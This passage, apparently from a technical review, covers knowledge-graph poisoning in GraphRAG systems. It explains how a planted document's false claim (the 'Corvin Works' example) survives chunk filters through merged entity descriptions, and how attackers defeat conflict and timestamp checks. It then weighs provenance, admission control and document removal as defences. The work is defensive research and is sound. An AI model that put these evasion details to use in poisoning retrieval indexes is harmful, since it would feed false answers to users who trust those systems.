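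The trial included no attack aimed specifically at the merged descriptions, which the filter doesn't inspect. It also tested the defences only against the attack on the graph, not against passage poisoning.

### Defenses that examine the graph

A few newer defences look for signs of poisoning in the graph itself. The review by He describes HoG-GRAG, which Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha presented at ACL 2026. HoG-GRAG splits a multi-hop question into an ordered series of simpler questions, checks each hop for inconsistencies, and removes the entities and relations that seem compromised.

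To find which company built the dam supplying Ferris, the system would first look up which dam supplies Ferris, then who built it. The second question might turn up both the Hale Company and the Corvin Works. Checking for conflicts at this step is sensible because they are easier to see in a simple question than in a long one. The extra questions presumably make each answer slower and more expensive.

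Such a check works only when there is a conflict to detect. If an attacker has edited the only document that names the builder, the second hop finds one company and the check detects nothing. It also detects nothing if merging has already resolved the contradiction in the attacker's favor. When a conflict is visible, the system still has to choose which statement to remove, and both GragPoison and KEPo supply a story that makes the true one look outdated.

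This story is a particular problem for *Write-Time Conflict Governance* (2026), a preprint that He also reviews. It proposes using timestamps and confidence to settle conflicts between relations before they enter the graph. Microsoft GraphRAG lacks such a step and never compares two relations that lead to different entities. But a rule that favors recent statements would help an attacker, who can write any date into the text. If the software uses the upload date instead, the planted document will still usually be newer than the true one.

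Two other designs that He mentions are LedgerRAG and a system by Wu and colleagues. LedgerRAG records the evidence for each claim, including how authoritative its source is and how long it remains valid. The system by Wu and colleagues detects poisoned agent memories with a second graph that is not used for retrieval. All of these methods weigh sources against one another, so they depend on enough sources being sound. Researchers have tended to test defenses one at a time, and the results from He are a reason not to assume that such defenses would work well together.

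### Why filtering retrieved text comes too late

Filtering chunks doesn't stop the same content from arriving in a merged description. Even if the filter drops the chunk from document 4, the planted document, the description of MARLOW DAM may still credit the Corvin Works.

He found evidence of this in the attacks that still succeeded. With the filter on, the attacker's value appeared in 5 of 216 answers, none of which cited a planted chunk. Two later runs produced 9 and 11 such answers. The attacker's values were probably not chance errors, because none of 450 answers from a clean index met the definition of a successful attack. Captured contexts for two of the questions contained the false claim only in entity or relation descriptions.

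A test with a legitimate document supports the same conclusion. He took a genuine amendment to the fire safety rules and wrote 20 questions that depended on it. The system answered 3 correctly without the amendment, 16 with it indexed and on the approved list, and 17 with it indexed but not on the list. The filter blocked every chunk of the unlisted amendment, but its distinctive wording still reached the model through descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions that He could check.

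In conventional RAG, a system can keep a few planted passages from deciding the outcome by dividing the retrieved passages into groups, answering from each group separately and combining the answers. Merging also rules out this defence in GraphRAG, because a single description may already combine true and planted passages, and no later grouping can separate them.

Planted text can influence an answer even when none of it reaches the model. In work on graph memories, Fei and colleagues (2026) found that a defence that checks only the sources of retrieved records can't detect an untrusted change to the graph that affects which records the search selects. In GraphRAG, planted supporting relations could push a true relation out of the limited context. If a filter then removed the planted relations, the model would receive neither those nor the true one.

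### Source records on descriptions

He recommends giving descriptions their own provenance. How much this helps depends on how detailed the records are. Microsoft GraphRAG already lists the chunks behind each entity, but only for the description as a whole. A filter could use such a list in two ways, and both have problems:

- It could keep a description if at least one source is approved. The description of MARLOW DAM would then pass, along with any false statement from document 4.
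- It could drop a description if any source is unapproved. An attacker could then remove the dam's entire description by mentioning the dam once in an unapproved document.

The strict rule is even less practical for community summaries. An attacker who planted one relation in each of the podcast graph's 34 highest-level communities could get every summary at that level rejected.

More detailed records would avoid this. The software could keep each document's descriptions separate and condense only the approved ones when someone asks a question, or it could maintain separate merged descriptions for approved and unapproved documents. Either would let a filter exclude the statement about the Corvin Works and keep the rest. The first would slow every answer, and the second would require more storage and more model calls during indexing. Neither would help if the operator had approved the planted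 document by mistake.

### Keeping documents out of the index

The more direct remedy is to apply the approved list before indexing. If the extraction model never receives document 4, it can't add to a description, raise an entity's degree, shift a community or appear in a summary. He recommends signing the list and including a hash for each file, authenticating the channel for amendments, logging every addition, and treating the right to add documents as a special privilege.

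He did not test this arrangement, but the amendment experiment suggests how much accuracy could drop while a new document awaits approval. The system answered 3 of 20 questions correctly without the amendment and 16 with it on the list. The chunk filter seemed to avoid this drop only because it didn't keep the document's content out.

Admission control suits a collection with a recognized authority behind it, such as building regulations or a company's manuals, but is harder to apply to web pages or a wiki. The hash would detect every edit like those Wen and colleagues made, but it would also flag every legitimate correction, and someone would have to review each one. Admission control is even harder to apply to an agent's shared memory, because ordinary users are supposed to write to it. Even careful reviewers can miss one false sentence in a long document.

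### Removing a document that got in

An operator who discovers a planted document has to undo its effects at every step of the pipeline. Deleting only its chunks would leave the false content in the descriptions, much as He's chunk filter did. The table shows what it would take to remove document 4 completely.

| Stored material | Work required |
|---|---|
| Chunks from document 4 | Delete them and their embeddings |
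| CORVIN WORKS and its relation with the dam | Delete both, since no other document mentions them |
| Description of MARLOW DAM | Condense it again from documents 1 and 2 only, and replace its embedding |
| Degrees and communities | Recount the relations and run the clustering again |
| Summaries of communities affected by the change | Write them again, starting at the lowest level |

In LightRAG, which doesn't form communities, the operator can skip the clustering and the summaries. The descriptions still have to be rebuilt.

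Removing a document is harder than adding one. The software can add a document by combining a new description with the existing one, but to take a statement out of a condensed description, it needs the separate descriptions that the model wrote for each chunk. If the operator hasn't kept them, the model has to reread at least the remaining chunks that mention the affected entities.

The simplest approach is to rebuild everything, and Liang and colleagues say that GraphRAG needs complete re-indexing when the collection changes. Rebuilding the podcast collection, which has 1,669 chunks and at least 1,310 community summaries, would take about 3,000 model calls, not counting those that condense descriptions. The new graph would also differ from the old one in places unrelated to the planted document, because extraction varies from run to run. Saving the model's output for each chunk would avoid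 most of that variation and all the repeated extraction.

The operator first has to find the document. Dahal and Xiong list several tools that trace an answer to the passages responsible for it. In a graph system, such a tool may lead only to a merged description with dozens of source chunks, which someone would then have to read. Searching for "Corvin Works" would be a faster way to find the planted documents and check the rebuilt index. It would still miss a false statement that credits an existing company or calls the dam the Osk Barrage, so the operator should also search for the other names.
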